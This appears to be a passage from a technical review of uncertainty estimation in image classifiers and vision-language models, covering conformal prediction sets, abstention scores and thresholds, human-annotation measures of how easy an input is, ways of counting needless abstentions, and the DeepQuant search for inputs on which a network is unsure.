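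### The size of a conformal prediction set

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. It starts with a nonconformity score s(x, y), which measures how badly label y fits input x. A common choice is one minus the probability of y. Engineers compute this score for the true labels of n held-out calibration images. As Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, set out, each candidate label for a new input then gets a p-value:

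π(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above a chosen error level α. If the calibration images and the new input are of the same kind, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over inputs. A large set is the usual sign of uncertainty.

Set size can be a misleading measure of uncertainty, as the 3 on the envelope shows. Its most likely label, "3", has a nonconformity score of 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. Suppose that 9 of 99 calibration images have a score that high. The p-value of "3" is then 10/100, which is above an α of 0.05, and "5" and "8" may well be included too, making a set of three. But with a more accurate network, perhaps only three calibration images score that high. The p-value of "3" is then 0.04, the other two labels have p-values no higher than that, and the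 set is empty. A system that treats smaller sets as more certain would rank this digit as the most certain of all, so it needs a separate rule for empty sets, and the sensible one is to abstain.

Set size is also coarse, since it has at most K + 1 values for K labels. Chau and colleagues show two inputs whose sets are the same size, although one has much weaker rivals to its top label. They study finer scores computed directly from the p-values. One is an older score, the second-largest p-value, which measures the strongest rival to the top label. Others combine the p-values of all the labels. In their experiments, these scores often recovered ranking information that set size had lost, but whether they beat scores computed from ordinary probabilities depended on the task and the nonconformity score. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give set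 size a firmer basis by proving that its reduction tracks a generalized kind of information gain. They also found that it can rank the usefulness of input features differently from mutual information.

### Which scores best predict errors

In theory, the simplest score is best for deciding when to abstain. Hofman and colleagues prove that a system minimizes its expected loss, averaged over all rejection rates, if it answers inputs in order of their expected loss, lowest first. If every mistake is equally bad, the expected loss is one minus the probability that the top label is right, so the best score is the top label's probability, averaged over the ensemble if there is one. Disagreement alone is the wrong score for abstaining, though mutual information was the best of three disagreement scores at detecting images from unfamiliar datasets.

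The proof assumes that the probabilities reflect the real chance of error, and an uncertainty example with the right top label violates that assumption. The network gives the envelope's 3 a 61% chance of being something else, while any clerk would put that chance near zero. Reordering based on the same probabilities isn't guaranteed to fix this, because a truly ambiguous digit might produce the same three probabilities.

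The simple scores perform similarly. Kuboyama compared top probability, margin and entropy on five types of network, each tested on two sets of small photographs. The comparison used the share of all images that a system answers wrongly, averaged over every level of coverage. Each score was best in at least one of the first four comparisons. The method needed the true labels of 68% to 91% of the 10,000 test images to identify the best score with certainty, so an engineer can't rely on a small labeled sample to choose a score.

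More elaborate scores have improved little on top probability. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested top probability and 18 other existing scores on ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and unusually hard natural images. They report the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the ViT-B/16 classifier, top probability reached 0.854, the largest raw score before softmax 0.802, and the distance to similar training images only 0.494. Across the three classifiers reported in most detail, only one of the 18 other scores beat top probability on any of them, by 0.0002.

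Their own method, CANARY, uses information that top probability misses. ViT-B/16 represents each image as 768 numbers before choosing a label, and small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave the top probability almost unchanged. CANARY takes the part of this representation that the main patterns in the training data don't explain, and checks whether it looks typical of the predicted class. It matched or beat top probability in 379 of 385 combinations of classifier and test set, but the gain was often very small, such as from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on the weaker EfficientNet-B4.

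CANARY targets confident mistakes and would move few uncertainty examples up from the bottom of its ranking. It converts an image's confidence and typicality to percentiles among correctly classified images, then computes w × log(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × log(typicality percentile). The best w was 0.95 for the strongest classifiers. With that weight, a clear 3 in the bottom 1% by confidence stays near the bottom of the ranking, because it can score no higher than −4.4 even if it is perfectly typical, while an image in the middle on both measures scores −0.7.

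Ensembles may help more on harder tasks. Rabanser and Papernot trained an extra component to predict a classifier's losses and checked whether it could rank answers better than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, it added almost nothing for any method. Across their experiments, it added little to five-network ensembles or to a training method with a built-in "abstain" class.

### How rescaling moves inputs in and out of the class

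Temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant T, can change whether the same input counts as uncertain. Suppose a network chooses between the labels "3" and "8", and its score for "3" is higher by 2 points. At T = 1, its confidence in "3" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. At T = 2, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the confidence falls to 73%. If the system abstains when confidence is below 80%, it answers at T = 1 but abstains at T = 2.

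The margin rule is just as sensitive to temperature. With two labels, the margin is below 10 points whenever the gap between the original scores is below about 0.2 × T, so doubling the temperature doubles the range of score gaps that count as unclear. A count of uncertainty examples means little unless the researchers report both the temperature and the threshold.

An engineer can undo the change by lowering the threshold from 80% to 67%, which would restore every decision. An 80% confidence corresponds to a score gap of log 4, or 1.39, and at T = 2 that gap gives a confidence of 67%. According to *Knowing When to Answer* (2026), temperature scaling has no effect on selective prediction because it preserves the ranking of inputs.

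That is exactly true only with two labels. Kuboyama's two images are a counterexample with three. At T = 1, the first has the higher confidence, 60% against 55%. Setting T to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives 70% for the first image and 75% for the second. The order reverses because a lower temperature puts more weight on the gap between the top two labels, and the second image has the less probable runner-up. Such swaps seem rare, but they matter most for inputs near the threshold.

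### Setting the threshold

If the costs are known, they fix the threshold. Let a wrong answer cost E and a call on the fallback cost F. If the network is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)E on average, so the system should answer when

p > 1 − F/E.

If a misrouted letter costs a dollar and having a clerk check it costs 5 cents, the threshold is 95%. If the check costs 20 cents, the threshold is 80%. The formula requires p to be the probability of being right, so a margin or an entropy can't simply replace it.

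The system also needs that probability to be accurate. At 39% confidence, labeling the envelope's digit a 3 appears to cost 61 cents on average, so the system pays the clerk 5 cents instead. If the label actually has a 99% chance of being right, answering would have cost 1 cent on average, and the system has wasted 4 cents. The loss is trivial for one letter, but it grows with the number of such letters and the price of the fallback.

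Engineers who can't quantify how bad errors are often start from a target instead. Choi and colleagues describe choosing the threshold on held-out data to reach a desired accuracy or coverage. Coverage is the easier target because it needs no labels. For 80% coverage on 10,000 held-out images, an engineer sorts them from most to least confident and sets the threshold at the 8,000th image's score. This works with any score that ranks inputs, calibrated or not. But the fallback then receives a fifth of the inputs no matter how easy they are, and that share will change if later inputs differ from the held-out ones.

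Choosing a threshold to reach a target accuracy requires labels. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* uses thresholds that aim for accuracies of 99.0%, 99.5% and 99.9% on the answered inputs, and reports what share of all inputs the classifier then answers correctly. Reporting both is useful because each needless abstention lowers that share. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a stricter version, which picks a threshold on top probability so that the error rate has a stated chance, such as 95%, of staying within a target.

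Verifying a strict error target takes a lot of data. An engineer who fixes a threshold in advance needs about 300 answers without a mistake to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, because a network with a true error rate of 1% would still produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). For a target of 0.1%, the engineer needs about 3,000. Trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the best weakens the guarantee, unless the calculation accounts for it.

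### Confidence that a model states in words

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can also serve as classifiers. To measure a model's confidence, a user can ask it for a number, or an engineer with access to its internals can read the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two on Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware. The models had to pick the right name for each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with the photographs blurred, darkened, compressed or otherwise degraded, for 19 conditions in all.

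Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, so it would answer nearly everything with a threshold of 80% and abstain on nearly everything with a threshold of 95%. SmolVLM mostly gave no number. In a small pilot with three prompts, only one of five attempts produced one.

Token probabilities separated Qwen2-VL's right and wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. On clean photographs, the chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one was 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence. This is weak evidence, because the model got only one of the 100 photographs wrong. The conditions with more errors provide better evidence. The figures were 0.91 and 0.69 under strong glare, with 13 errors, and 0.96 and 0.57 under heavy motion blur, with seven.

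Token probability and stated confidence were both unreliable on very dark photographs. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below random guessing, while its stated confidence was still 87%. Its token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones only 62% of the time, and its stated confidence did so 68% of the time. SmolVLM's token probabilities did no better than chance on these photographs.

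Temperature scaling made this worse, because a single constant can't correct underconfidence in one condition and overconfidence in another. In a separate run, Ferdous fitted T = 0.5 on clean photographs, where the model was right about 99% of the time but its confidence was typically 90%. Scaling raised that 90% to about 99%, and the calibration error on clean photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In the dark photographs, it raised confidence from 87% to about 98%, and the calibration error rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

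Ferdous averaged the token probabilities over the whole answer, which can hide the model's uncertainty when an answer has several tokens. Suppose a dish's name takes four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 40% and the other three 99%, since the start of the name settles the rest. The average is 84%, although the model was far from sure which dish to name. The probability of each complete label would be more comparable to an ordinary classifier's scores.

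Ferdous tested only two models of about two billion parameters, and did not test whether the gap between the two signals narrows in larger models. Ferdous also cites an earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that, in language models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than estimates based on the model's own probabilities.

Some researchers train models to give more accurate confidence scores. *VL-Calibration* (2026) separates a model's confidence in what it sees from its confidence in its reasoning. A manual review of 1,000 of the model's answers found that most wrong answers with high confidence (above 0.40) came from visual details that the model had misperceived or invented. In the rest, the model had relied on prior expectations instead of the image.

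Such training may improve a model's stated confidence without tying it to the model's reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written reasoning and measured how far the distribution of its stated confidence moved. Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in what it saw hardly moved in 64% to 73% of cases before VL-Calibration training, and in 70% to 79% afterward. If such a model reports low confidence on a clear photograph, its written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to the cause.

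## Testing whether people find the input easy, and counting the cases

To count uncertainty examples, researchers have to establish which inputs are human-easy, meaning that people agree on the label, choose it quickly and feel sure of it. Researchers have to measure each of these separately, and sometimes an input is easy by one measure but not by another.

### Agreement among annotators

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Each participant saw 200 images and clicked one of ten labels for each, as quickly and accurately as possible but with no time limit. Every 20 trials, an obvious image served as an attention check. The researchers dropped 14 of the 2,571 participants for scoring below 75% on these checks, which left 511,400 labels. The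 resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each label for each image. The researchers paid each participant $1.50, for a total of less than $4,000.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, report that the annotators were unanimous on only 3,565 of the images. Unanimity is too strict a test of ease, because one wrong click out of 51 breaks it, so the other 64% shouldn't all be called hard. If every image were clear and each click had a 2% chance of being a slip, all 51 people would agree on about 36% of the images (0.98⁵¹ ≈ 0.357), which is almost exactly the observed share. Some of the disagreement must still be real, since the second most popular label is often a similar animal, such as a horse for a deer.

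A small panel has the opposite problem. Suppose one person in five would mislabel an image. Five people will still all choose the right label about 33% of the time, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The table shows how the chance of unanimity changes with the size of the panel, for such an image and for a clear one:

| People per image | Unanimous on an image that 20% of people mislabel | Unanimous on a clear image, with 2% slips |
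|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 20 | 1% | 67% |
| 51 | 0.001% | 36% |

Using a large panel and allowing a few slips avoids both problems. If 51 people label each image and the rule allows up to three dissenters, 98% of the clear images pass, compared with only 0.5% of the images that one person in five mislabels.

Most datasets have much smaller panels. FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion, has at most ten labels per image. The image sets CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H have roughly four to six, according to *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*. When five people agree on an image, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of people who would label it differently is still 45%.

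The answer options matter too. CIFAR-10H participants had to pick one of the ten labels, so anyone who couldn't tell had to guess. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) instead asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. About six people judged each image, and they could reject all ten digits. The images came from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and from Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of computer-generated digits designed to be ambiguous.

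People agreed unanimously on 60% of the MNIST digits in the study and on 19% of the generated ones. In some of the unanimous cases, a few annotators gave the same label as everyone else but marked the digit as "unsure", so agreement alone doesn't show that people found a digit easy.

### Speed and certainty

People can also agree on a label after a long look. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how long people need to see an object to recognize it. They used 5,000 photographs of household objects, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, whose contributors photographed objects in their own homes. They showed each photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, then replaced it with a patterned image to disrupt further visual processing. The participant chose the object's name from a list of 50, with no time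 limit. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and nobody saw the same one twice. After removing faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers for 4,771 photographs.

The researchers define an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest duration at which at least half of the participants name the object correctly. Most images in both collections were easy by this measure, and nearly 90% of the performance that such benchmarks measure comes from easy images. The researchers suggest this is partly because dataset builders who keep only images on which several annotators quickly agree tend to discard the hard ones.

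Requiring only half the answers to be right is a weak test of whether people find an image easy. With seven people, four right answers are enough, and an image that only 30% of people can name at a given duration would get at least four about 13% of the time. A stricter test would need more people at each duration, and testing them in a laboratory would also help. When Mayo and colleagues tested 12 people on 200 images in a laboratory, accuracy after 10 seconds was nearly 100%, about 10 points higher than online. They attributed the gap to distraction, which also makes it plausible that many of the lone dissenters in CIFAR-10H were careless.

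The strictness of the time limit can considerably change the count of uncertainty examples. In the same study, most models were much less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognise, while people in the laboratory were still nearly perfect given enough time. Counting only images that people recognise in 50 milliseconds would therefore exclude many of the inputs that are hard for networks. For a clerk who reads addresses, a limit of a second or two seems more sensible.

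Response time is easier to record, since any labelling website can log it. *How hard can it be?* (2017) used it to score the difficulty of 11,540 photographs, by timing how long people took to decide whether a certain kind of object was present. These times measure how hard it is to search a scene, which also depends on clutter and on the number and size of the objects. Mayo and colleagues also recorded response times, and quick answers seemed more likely to be right. But they shuffled the 50 names for every image, so each response time includes time spent finding the right name.

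Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Five people judged each of 225 pairs and rated their certainty from 1 to 6. Average certainty was 5.4 when all five agreed, but still 4.8 when they split three to two. People can evidently be sure of conflicting answers, so high certainty is useful as an extra requirement but can't replace agreement.

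### When the network is right to be unsure

A network should be unsure about some inputs, like the squiggle that could be a 5 or an S. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) calls an input truly ambiguous if more than one label has a probability above zero given that input, P(c|x) > 0. This depends on the input and the task, not on the network, so an input can lie on a network's decision boundary and still have only one reasonable label.

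Taken literally, the definition covers almost every input, because there is always a tiny chance that the writer of a clear 3 meant an 8. Researchers therefore need a cut-off on, for example, the share of annotators who choose a second label. Inputs just short of the cut-off are neither easy for people nor evenly ambiguous, so it is best to report them separately.

Weiss and colleagues ran a standard classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test digits and took the 300 with the highest entropy. They judged only 18 of these possibly ambiguous, which suggests that high entropy is a poor guide to ambiguity. Of the remaining 282, some weren't valid digits, and others were clear digits to which the network did not confidently assign one label. These clear digits are natural uncertainty examples if other people agree with the researchers' judgment. Weiss and colleagues don't say how many of the 282 were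 clear, so we can't calculate the rate of uncertainty examples from their figures.

Because real ambiguous digits were scarce, the researchers wrote a program, AmbiGuess, to make them. For each pair of digits, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The training pushes the two digits into separate clusters, and the program generates new images from points between the clusters. The researchers then trained classifiers on a mixture of these images and ordinary digits. On new ambiguous images, the classifiers' top label was right only 53% of the time, but their top two labels were the intended pair 95% of the time. A classifier's uncertainty about an ambiguous image can therefore be specific to the labels that fit it. If a network splits its probability between "3" and "5" on an image that people think could be "3" or "8", its uncertainty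 has some cause other than the ambiguity people see.

A network labelled the digits in Ambiguous-MNIST and selected the ambiguous ones. When Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to label the images, the most common answer differed from the original label for about 33% of them. Together with the 19% on which people were unanimous, this suggests that a researcher who lets a network decide which images are ambiguous will include a fair number that people can read easily.

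### Counting the cases

To estimate how common uncertainty examples are, a researcher should draw inputs at random from those the system normally receives, without looking at the network's confidence. The annotators must see the same image the network receives, and they shouldn't see its answer. The researcher decides in advance what counts as easy for people, for example that at least 48 of 51 annotators agree and that their median response time is under two seconds. The network then labels the inputs that meet this standard, using the same confidence score and threshold as in normal use.

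The following counts are invented. Of 10,000 images, 9,000 pass the human test, and the network does this with them:

| | Top label right | Top label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 360 | 90 | 450 |
| At or above the threshold | 8,505 | 45 | 8,550 |
| Total | 8,865 | 135 | 9,000 |

"Right" here means that the network's top label is the one people agreed on. The rates, as shares of the 9,000 human-easy images, are:

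- Uncertainty examples: 450/9,000 = 5.0%
- Needless abstentions: 360/9,000 = 4.0%
- Low-confidence errors: 90/9,000 = 1.0%
- Confident errors: 45/9,000 = 0.5%

Wilson's method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 5.5% for the uncertainty-example rate. This interval accounts for chance in which images the researcher sampled, but not for flaws in the human test, which can matter more.

Suppose a fifth of people would mislabel each of the other 1,000 images, and the researcher has only five annotators per image and requires them to be unanimous. About 328 of these images would pass by luck. Networks tend to have lower confidence on such images, so the network might be below its threshold on half of those that pass. That would add 164 false cases to the 450 real ones and raise the measured rate to 6.6%, well outside the interval.

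An operator may also want to know how much of the fallback's work is avoidable. If the network is also below its threshold on 600 of the 1,000 images that fail the human test, it abstains 1,050 times in all. The 360 needless abstentions involve only 4% of the easy images, but they are then 34% of the fallback's workload.

The label people give an input is a better reference than the one that came with the dataset. Pavlovic and colleagues found that about 3% of the MNIST labels in their study changed when they took the annotators' most popular answer, and an error of that size would obscure a confident-error rate of 0.5%. The problem largely disappears on inputs that people find easy. On the digits that people read unanimously, the study's networks had the same accuracy with the old labels as with the new ones.

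### Why accuracy and calibration error hide the rate

In the invented example, the network's accuracy on human-easy images is 98.5%. Another network could make the same 135 mistakes and give every answer, right or wrong, with high confidence. Its accuracy would be the same, but it would have no uncertainty examples and three times as many confident errors.

Calibration error doesn't separate easy images from hard ones either, because it averages over groups of predictions, where underconfidence on easy images can cancel out overconfidence on hard ones. For example, a network might make 100 predictions with 60% confidence, half on clear images and half on murky ones. If it is right on 48 of the clear images and 12 of the murky ones, it is right on 60 of the 100, so the calibration error is zero even though the network is badly underconfident on the clear images.

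Even when the underconfidence occurs, it barely changes the average calibration error. Suppose the network's average confidence on the 450 images below the threshold is 60%, but it classifies 80% of them correctly. These images add only 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 to the expected calibration error, about a tenth of the total that Hekler and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt.

Pavlovic and colleagues therefore report results separately for images on which people agree and images on which they don't. LeNet, a small network they trained on the original MNIST labels, was right on 94% of the digits that people read unanimously but only 74% of the others, judged by the new labels. Splitting the images this way is the main step towards a rate of uncertainty examples, and the remaining step is to count how often the network falls below its threshold on the images that people agree on.

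### What studies have found

No study appears to have published this rate, the share of human-easy inputs on which a network falls below its threshold. Singh and Pakrashi come closest. They fine-tuned eight image classifiers from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) and counted how often the eight disagreed about the label:

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which people were unanimous | 3,565 | 1,001 |
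| Classifiers split on these | 255 (7.2%) | 186 (18.6%) |
| Images on which people were divided | 6,435 | 2,571 |
| Classifiers split on these | 1,391 (21.6%) | 1,376 (53.5%) |

The classifiers disagreed about three times as often when people were divided, so their uncertainty is related to how difficult people find the images. But they also disagreed on a fair number of images that nobody found confusing. Singh and Pakrashi regard these cases as inefficient rather than unsafe, because people are sent images that they can resolve easily.

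These percentages could be higher or lower than the rate for a single network. When people are unanimous and the classifiers split, at least one classifier has contradicted the people, but it may have done so with high confidence. All eight classifiers could also be unsure of an image and still choose the same label. The classifiers' average confidence was below 95% on 16% of the CIFAR-10H images and 51% of the FER+ images. Counting how many of these images had unanimous human labels would come close to giving the missing rate, but Singh and Pakrashi report correlations instead.

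They are more worried about the opposite mismatch, the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images on which all eight classifiers agreed and people did not. The problem is probably smaller than this figure suggests, because an image is counted if just one of about 51 people disagreed with the rest, and most of the classifiers were wrong on only eight of the 5,044.

Correlations between human disagreement and a network's uncertainty are mostly weak. For single classifiers, Singh and Pakrashi found correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* reports at most 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, practically zero on CIFAR-N and at most 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, whose photographs contain added noise. On images that people labelled correctly and the network misclassified, the correlation was never above 0.10.

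Such figures can't be turned into a rate. Human disagreement is close to zero on every human-easy input, so it has almost no variation for the network's uncertainty to correlate with. Within that group, the correlation could be near zero both for a network that was confident on every image and for one that was randomly uncertain on many.

The choice of training labels affects how closely a network's uncertainty matches people's. Pavlovic and colleagues trained LeNet either on the most popular label or on the full distribution of human answers. On MNIST, training on the full distribution strengthened the correlation between the network's confidence and the share of unsure annotators from −0.47 to −0.70. On the generated digits, it reduced average confidence from 0.73 to 0.61 where people disagreed, as it should, but also from 0.92 to 0.89 where people were unanimous. The second drop is small,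 though it could push some easy digits below a confidence threshold.

Individual cases are easier to find than figures for how often they occur. Peterson and colleagues show CIFAR-10 photographs for which people and the study's best conventionally trained network prefer the same label, but the network is underconfident. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to search for related cases. It uses CIFAR-10H to select images that are simple for people and resemble much of the training data, then looks for those on which the network reaches a stable answer only in its last layers. The causes included cluttered backgrounds and writing in the picture. These images are only candidates for uncertainty, because the network may still be confident in an answer it reaches late.

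Objects in unusual positions are another likely source of such inputs. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people with unlimited viewing time were nearly 100% accurate, while the best vision-only network reached 82%. Participants chose between the right label and a wrong one the researchers picked using another network's predictions. The comparison is of accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the networks were unsure of these objects or confidently wrong.

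In *PriorProbe* (2026), researchers selected 65 photographs of faces for which an emotion classifier gave none of its seven labels more than 25%, then asked people to choose an emotion and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Researchers can use this kind of design to measure what share of a network's uncertain inputs people find easy, which is useful for planning a fallback. They can't use it to measure how often the network is uncertain about inputs that people find easy, because it leaves out all the faces that the network classified with more confidence. Emotions are also a difficult test case because people often disagree about them.

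### Vision-language models

Riedler and colleagues tested 13 vision-language models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on their picture-and-sentence task. They calculated each model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the three possible answers. The median correlation between this uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.15.

Their design offers better evidence than the correlation, because the same people and models also judged each sentence against a written caption of the picture. People disagreed with each other about as much when given the picture as when given the caption, and at the same level of agreement they were about equally sure. The models were less sure with the picture than with the caption. Average entropy was higher for 11 of the 13 models, and the average conformal prediction set was larger for all 13.

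So the models had uncertainty that people didn't share, but some of it was warranted. The models agreed with the majority of people on 70% to 91% of the caption questions but only 45% to 62% of the picture questions. They were especially bad at detecting when a picture contradicted a sentence. Much of the extra uncertainty may therefore have accompanied wrong answers, which would make those cases low-confidence errors. All five annotators agreed on 92 of the picture questions. Counting the models' low-confidence answers on those 92 would be more informative about uncertainty examples than the averages are.

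Some models abstain far too often when the prompt gives them the option. In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) told models to answer "5" if a question was unanswerable. LLaVA 7B, a small open model, answered "5" to 97% of 1,000 ordinary questions that had answers and to 97% of the unanswerable ones, so its abstentions were practically useless for telling the two apart.

The prompt may largely explain the 97% figure. It required an option number but listed no options, and "5" was the only number it included as a possible answer. When the researchers listed four possible answers to the unanswerable questions, LLaVA abstained at most 4% of the time. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model was uncertain about the images.

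*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested abstention on questions about where objects are in a scene, including some that nobody could answer because something blocked the view. No model had both precision and recall above 55%. Precision is the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Models that abstained fairly often also did so on many questions with a visible answer, which limited their precision. Some of those questions may be hard for people too, since a question with a visible answer isn't necessarily easy.

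The same gap affects research on damaged images. Ferdous found that SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% when the food photographs were very dark, but didn't test whether people could still name the dishes. Human data for such tests already exist for some visual questions. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes training data in which ten people answered each question and marked their confidence as "yes", "maybe" or "no". A researcher could keep the questions on which all ten gave the same answer and marked "yes", then count how many of them a model is unsure about.

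## Searching for uncertainty examples near a given input

Even a small picture has far too many slightly altered versions for anyone to test them all. If each of 784 pixels can be one step brighter, one step darker or unchanged, the number of versions has 375 digits. Xu, Ruan and Huang's program DeepQuant searches this space for altered pictures on which the network is unsure, and estimates how far a picture can change before the network becomes unsure. The program found such pictures, but its estimate is less trustworthy than the theorem behind it suggests.

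### From a rate of change to a safe radius

DeepQuant needs a safety expression s(x), a number calculated from the network's probabilities that turns negative when the output is unacceptable. For uncertainty examples, this is

s(x) = D(x) − ε

where D is the divergence from uniform and ε is the developer's limit. The confident output in the earlier comparison of scores, with 91% for one label, has a D of 1.85. Suppose ε is 0.65, which is about the D of an output with 64% for one label and the rest spread evenly. Then s(x) is 1.2.

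The next quantity, Q, is the steepest rate at which s changes between x and any other picture x̂ in the perturbation ball:

Q = max |s(x) − s(x̂)| / ‖x − x̂‖

For example, if a picture at a distance of 0.1 has an s of 0.8, then s has changed by 0.4 and the rate is 4.

Xu, Ruan and Huang prove that s isn't negative anywhere within a distance of s(x)/Q from x. At a distance r from x, s has fallen by at most Qr, so it is still at least s(x) − Qr, which isn't negative as long as r is at most s(x)/Q. If s(x) is 1.2 and Q is 4, the safe radius is 0.3. This radius must not exceed the radius of the ball in which Q was the steepest rate, because s might change faster outside that ball.

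The same theorem works for other safety expressions. To study adversarial examples, the researchers define s as the probability of the original top label minus that of the original runner-up, minus ε. With a positive ε, s turns negative before the label changes. If ε is 10 percentage points, for example, this happens when the lead drops below 10 points. A positive ε therefore includes uncertain inputs, although the researchers suggest it for finding confident mistakes. This expression would catch two-way ties that D misses, but only between the original top two labels.

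### Searching without gradients

To estimate Q, DeepQuant uses mesh adaptive direct search, a method that Charles Audet and John Dennis published in 2006. It works like this:

1. Start from the best picture so far, meaning the one with the steepest rate of change, and test other pictures on a grid around the pictures already tested.
2. If none of them is better, test pictures one step away from the best one in a set of directions. The basic directions brighten or darken a single pixel, and the program combines these to get others.
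3. If a test finds a better picture, continue from there, sometimes with larger steps. If not, halve the step size.
4. Stop when the steps are smaller than a millionth or the program has used up its allowance of network runs.

A 784-pixel image of a digit has 1,568 basic directions, and the second step can involve 785 or more pictures. DeepQuant evaluates them together on a graphics processor, which made it 25 times faster in a test with 1,000 digits. For the L₁ and L₂ norms, it also adds a penalty that keeps the search inside the ball.

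The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works even if the developer can't inspect the network or calculate the gradients that most attacks rely on. But it has to run the network many times.

### Why the computed radius may not be safe

The theorem requires the true Q, but a search can only give the steepest rate it has found. Under suitable conditions, mesh adaptive direct search provably approaches a point where no small step gives a steeper rate, but a steeper one may exist elsewhere.

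Suppose the search finds a Q of 4 and the program reports a safe radius of 0.3, but the true Q is 6. The theorem then guarantees a radius of only 0.2. The search might have missed a picture at a distance of 0.25 with an s of −0.05 (a rate of 5), which lies inside the reported safe ball.

The computed radius can also be too small. Q includes increases in s as well as decreases, so a picture on which D rises steeply would reduce the computed radius without making the network any less sure. The computed radius is therefore not a reliable lower or upper limit on the true safe radius. Even a correct radius would only rule out low values of D, and D isn't low for some exact two-way ties.

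Some evidence suggests that the search comes close to the right answer on small problems. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, Xu, Ruan and Huang found that DeepQuant's robustness results were almost the same as those of DeepGO, a slower program that they treated as the ground truth. DeepGO couldn't handle a network with the 784 inputs needed for a picture of a digit, so the researchers compared DeepQuant with random sampling instead. DeepQuant did better on all ten pictures, even though random sampling tried a million variants of each. This shows that random sampling is a poor method, but DeepQuant may not have found the steepest rate either.

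The paper's speed comparisons aren't about uncertainty either. In a reachability test on six small networks, DeepQuant averaged about 1.6 seconds, 108 times faster than a program called SHERLOCK. In the robustness test, it needed about 2,000 network runs, while DeepGO needed 13,000.

Another difficulty is that the picture with the steepest change need not be an uncertainty example. Moving a distance of 0.01 might reduce s from 1.2 to 1.14, a rate of 6, but the network still has a clear answer. The picture at 0.25 is an uncertainty example even though its rate is lower. The researchers therefore had the program minimise D directly to produce their uncertainty examples. This needs no guarantee, since anyone can check the resulting picture by running the network on it.

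### What the search found

The experiments used two main networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) with a test accuracy of 99.41% and one for CIFAR-10 photographs with 78.30%. The CIFAR-10 network was weak even for 2020. DeepQuant found uncertainty examples for both networks when it could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another search, with a limit of 0.1, it reduced the divergence to zero, so the network gave every label practically the same probability.

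The result at 0.1 is the most convincing, because people can usually recognise a picture after a change of that size. At 0.4, whether they can depends on the picture. In a purely black and white digit, the black background can become no brighter than 0.4 and the white ink no darker than 0.6. The ink is still brighter than the background everywhere, so the digit should be legible, though faint. A photograph has many intermediate tones, and if all its colour values are between 0.1 and 0.9, a change of up to 0.4 per value can turn it into a uniform grey square.

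This matters even more for the last experiment, in which Xu, Ruan and Huang compared six digit networks and found that uncertainty became much worse as the radius grew from 0 to 0.5. Some of this is true by definition, because a larger ball contains every picture in a smaller one, so the worst case can't improve. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around any picture also contains the uniformly grey image, which people are unsure about, so the network should be too.

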